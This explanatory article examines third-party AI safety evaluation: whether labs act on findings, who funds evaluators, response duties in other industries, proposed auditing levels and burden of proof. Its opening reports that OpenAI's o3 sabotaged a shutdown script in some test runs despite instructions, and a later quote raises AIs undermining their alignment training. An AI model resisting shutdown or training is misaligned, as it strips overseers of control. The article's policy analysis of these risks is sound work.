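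The same month, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a shutdown script in seven of 100 runs, despite being instructed to allow the shutdown. As far as anyone has reported, OpenAI has not announced a fix that it attributes to this finding. It may well have trained later models to behave better, but the public can't tell whether Palisade's work contributed.

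No AI company is known to have replied to the Belfer Center study by early December. But in October, Anthropic and OpenAI answered questions about a related issue, their control over what evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets* (2026) reports that both had sought significant control because they feared losing trade secrets. One person who knew about past dealings with the labs said these secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

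Stan (2026) summarizes the companies' replies in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reviews and approves reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it doesn't want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can say when the cuts were large.

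The 1,120 findings in the Belfer Center count can't include any that a company removed from a report. The count therefore misses private findings as well as private fixes, and companies may have acted on more or fewer of the private findings than of the public ones.

Counts of safety tests have the same weakness. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models from nine Chinese companies and found published safety results for only 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested the others privately, but customers can't use unpublished results to choose between models.

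### Who pays for outside tests

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to its evaluator and the evaluator's funders. Developers ran 68 percent of the 519 evaluations themselves, and outsiders ran the other 166 or so, roughly two per system card. The same outside organisations appeared repeatedly across different developers' cards, and developers funded some of the evaluators they used. Most of the money came from a small set of foundations, companies and governments, a greater concentration than chance alone would explain.

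Evaluators can get better at their work by doing it repeatedly for several developers. But a funder who worries most about biological weapons will pay for tests of biological weapons, and the evaluators who depend on that funder may all neglect the same other dangers. This is a concern rather than a finding, because the mapping did not measure whether evaluators with the same funders make the same errors.

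Payment by the developer creates a more direct conflict of interest. In September 2026 Anthropic named Faculty, a firm owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and is paying for the work. Google DeepMind also pays its outside testers. They choose their own methods, but the company's staff rate how serious the results are and write the reports, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). xAI told the institute that it had commissioned outside tests but didn't name the testers.

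The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has proposed minimum conditions for independence. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), these cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and when evaluators should withdraw because of a conflict of interest.

Foundation funding can also expose evaluators to criticism. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, expects opponents of AI regulation to point out that some evaluators share funders and personal histories with people who campaign for mandatory evaluations. He suggests that evaluators become ordinary, less mission-driven for-profit businesses, while governments and civil society decide where to use them. This would separate testing from campaigning, but it would make evaluators more independent of AI companies only if someone else paid them.

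### Duties to respond in other industries

Several industries give outsiders a permanent place inside companies. In the United States, a meat plant can't slaughter animals unless a federal inspector is present, and at least two resident inspectors work at each nuclear plant, as Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on embedded assessments. Inspectors can find problems, but someone also has to be responsible for fixing them.

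Under US drug law, if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learns of a danger that it thinks belongs on a drug's label, it notifies the manufacturer. The information can come from outsiders, such as researchers who publish in a medical journal. The manufacturer then has 30 days to propose a new label or explain in writing why the drug doesn't need one. After a short discussion period, the FDA can order the change, and a company that refuses risks fines. Because labels are public, anyone can check whether the company made the change.

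Transport has a weaker duty that might suit AI evaluators better. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but, like an AI evaluator, can't order anyone to act on its findings. When it sends a recommendation to the US transportation secretary, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days, stating whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it and giving reasons for any refusal. The board publishes its recommendations and rates the responses. This legal duty applies to the department, not to airlines or railways.

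Organizations that reply promptly to a recommendation may still be slow to act on it. In 1969, after a collision in Connecticut, the board first called for technology that stops trains automatically. People kept dying in the kind of crash the board had anticipated, but Congress didn't require the technology until 2008, after a crash near Los Angeles killed 25 people. Railways finished installing it in 2020.

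Still, requiring companies to reply in writing would make it much easier to study what they do with outsiders' findings. The Belfer Center researchers had to search for responses and could not tell whether a company had fixed a problem privately, declined to fix it for a reason, or ignored it. With written replies, they could have sorted the 154 findings into those three groups. OpenAI voluntarily published its reasons for rejecting some of the gpt-oss reviewers' recommendations.

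AI companies have few such duties. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with its rules on safety frameworks. The frameworks leave most outside testing to the company's discretion. In theirs, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise it "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible".

Charnock and colleagues want each developer to make a senior employee formally accountable for the response to evaluators' findings. The developer would publish which recommendations it will adopt and its plan for doing so, then report on its progress. Evaluators would list whatever remained undone and take serious cases to the board of directors, and eventually to the government.

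The lab with the email assistant could write a simple version of this into its contract with evaluators. The lab would have 30 days to mark each finding as fixed, scheduled to be fixed by a specific date, or declined for a stated reason. The evaluators would retest every fix and could publish the list of findings if the lab missed a deadline.

### A plan for auditing AI companies

In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors check AI companies much as accountants check a company's finances. Auditors would use confidential information to verify a company's claims about safety and security, and to compare what the company does with its own policies, the law and good practice elsewhere. They would look at the whole company, including how it uses AI internally, and cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour,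 theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels" according to how much an audit can establish. At level 1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum. At level 2, which they want the most advanced companies to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

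Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before taking a job at a company they had audited. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Auditors would also state the conditions under which each conclusion holds. If they approved the email assistant on the assumption that it never sends a message without asking, their approval would lapse as soon as the lab dropped that requirement.

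None of the proposal's eight principles requires a company to fix what auditors find. Brundage and colleagues write that auditing also needs meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply with them. Companies' own standards are a poor start, since SaferAI gave their frameworks low scores.

An industry body might impose penalties. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026, leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. Google DeepMind's chief executive had suggested modelling it on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the industry. An AI body without such powers would produce more findings, but companies wouldn't have to act on them.

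Many of the proposal's 48 authors work for organisations that might carry out the audits, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. Casper, the Belfer Center study's lead author, co-wrote both the proposal and Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments, so he had already argued for more outside scrutiny when the study appeared. This doesn't make the study's count wrong, but it is a good reason for someone with no stake in auditing to check how the researchers classified the findings.

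### Who has to prove what

Some campaigners who fear that AI could cause human extinction think outside evaluation does more harm than good. They argue that companies should have to prove their work is safe before continuing, whereas outside evaluation lets them continue unless an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous. The campaigners also say that evaluators can't show that a model is safe and depend on companies for access, and that evaluation only makes sense if the law requires companies to act on bad results.

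Who has the burden of proof can make a large practical difference. Suppose evaluators have time to give the email assistant 1,000 tasks and see no serious failure. The lab can launch if the evaluators have to prove danger. But if the lab has to prove that serious failures happen less than once in 100,000 tasks, it needs about 300,000 tasks without a serious failure.

The Belfer Center's single case of binding action supports the campaigners' point about the law. But the campaigners object mainly to what happens after an evaluation, and stopping evaluations would not shift the burden of proof onto companies. The history of US drug law suggests that this shift can happen in stages. In 1938, after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent had killed more than 100 people, the law began requiring manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. They didn't have to prove that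 drugs worked until 1962. Evaluators may be building the methods that a stricter AI law would need, although companies could also cite voluntary evaluations as a reason not to pass one.

Evaluators answer that, without them, the public has to take companies' word. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки*, a Ukrainian account of a TechCrunch report, quotes Alex Meinke of Apollo, who wants companies to be able to say whether an AI ever tried to undermine its own alignment training. He says the public now relies entirely on companies to check this thoroughly and report it truthfully, and that recent incidents show they will do neither by default. Evaluators who spoke to TechCrunch also said that the law should ideally back their access.

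The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a company that had to prove its model safe would still need somebody independent to check the proof. *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* proposes a similar division of labour, in which companies supply most of the facts and third parties analyse them. For the email assistant, the lab would run the 300,000 tasks and give the records to the evaluators, who would judge whether the tasks resembled real requests and whether they included a case involving a former husband.
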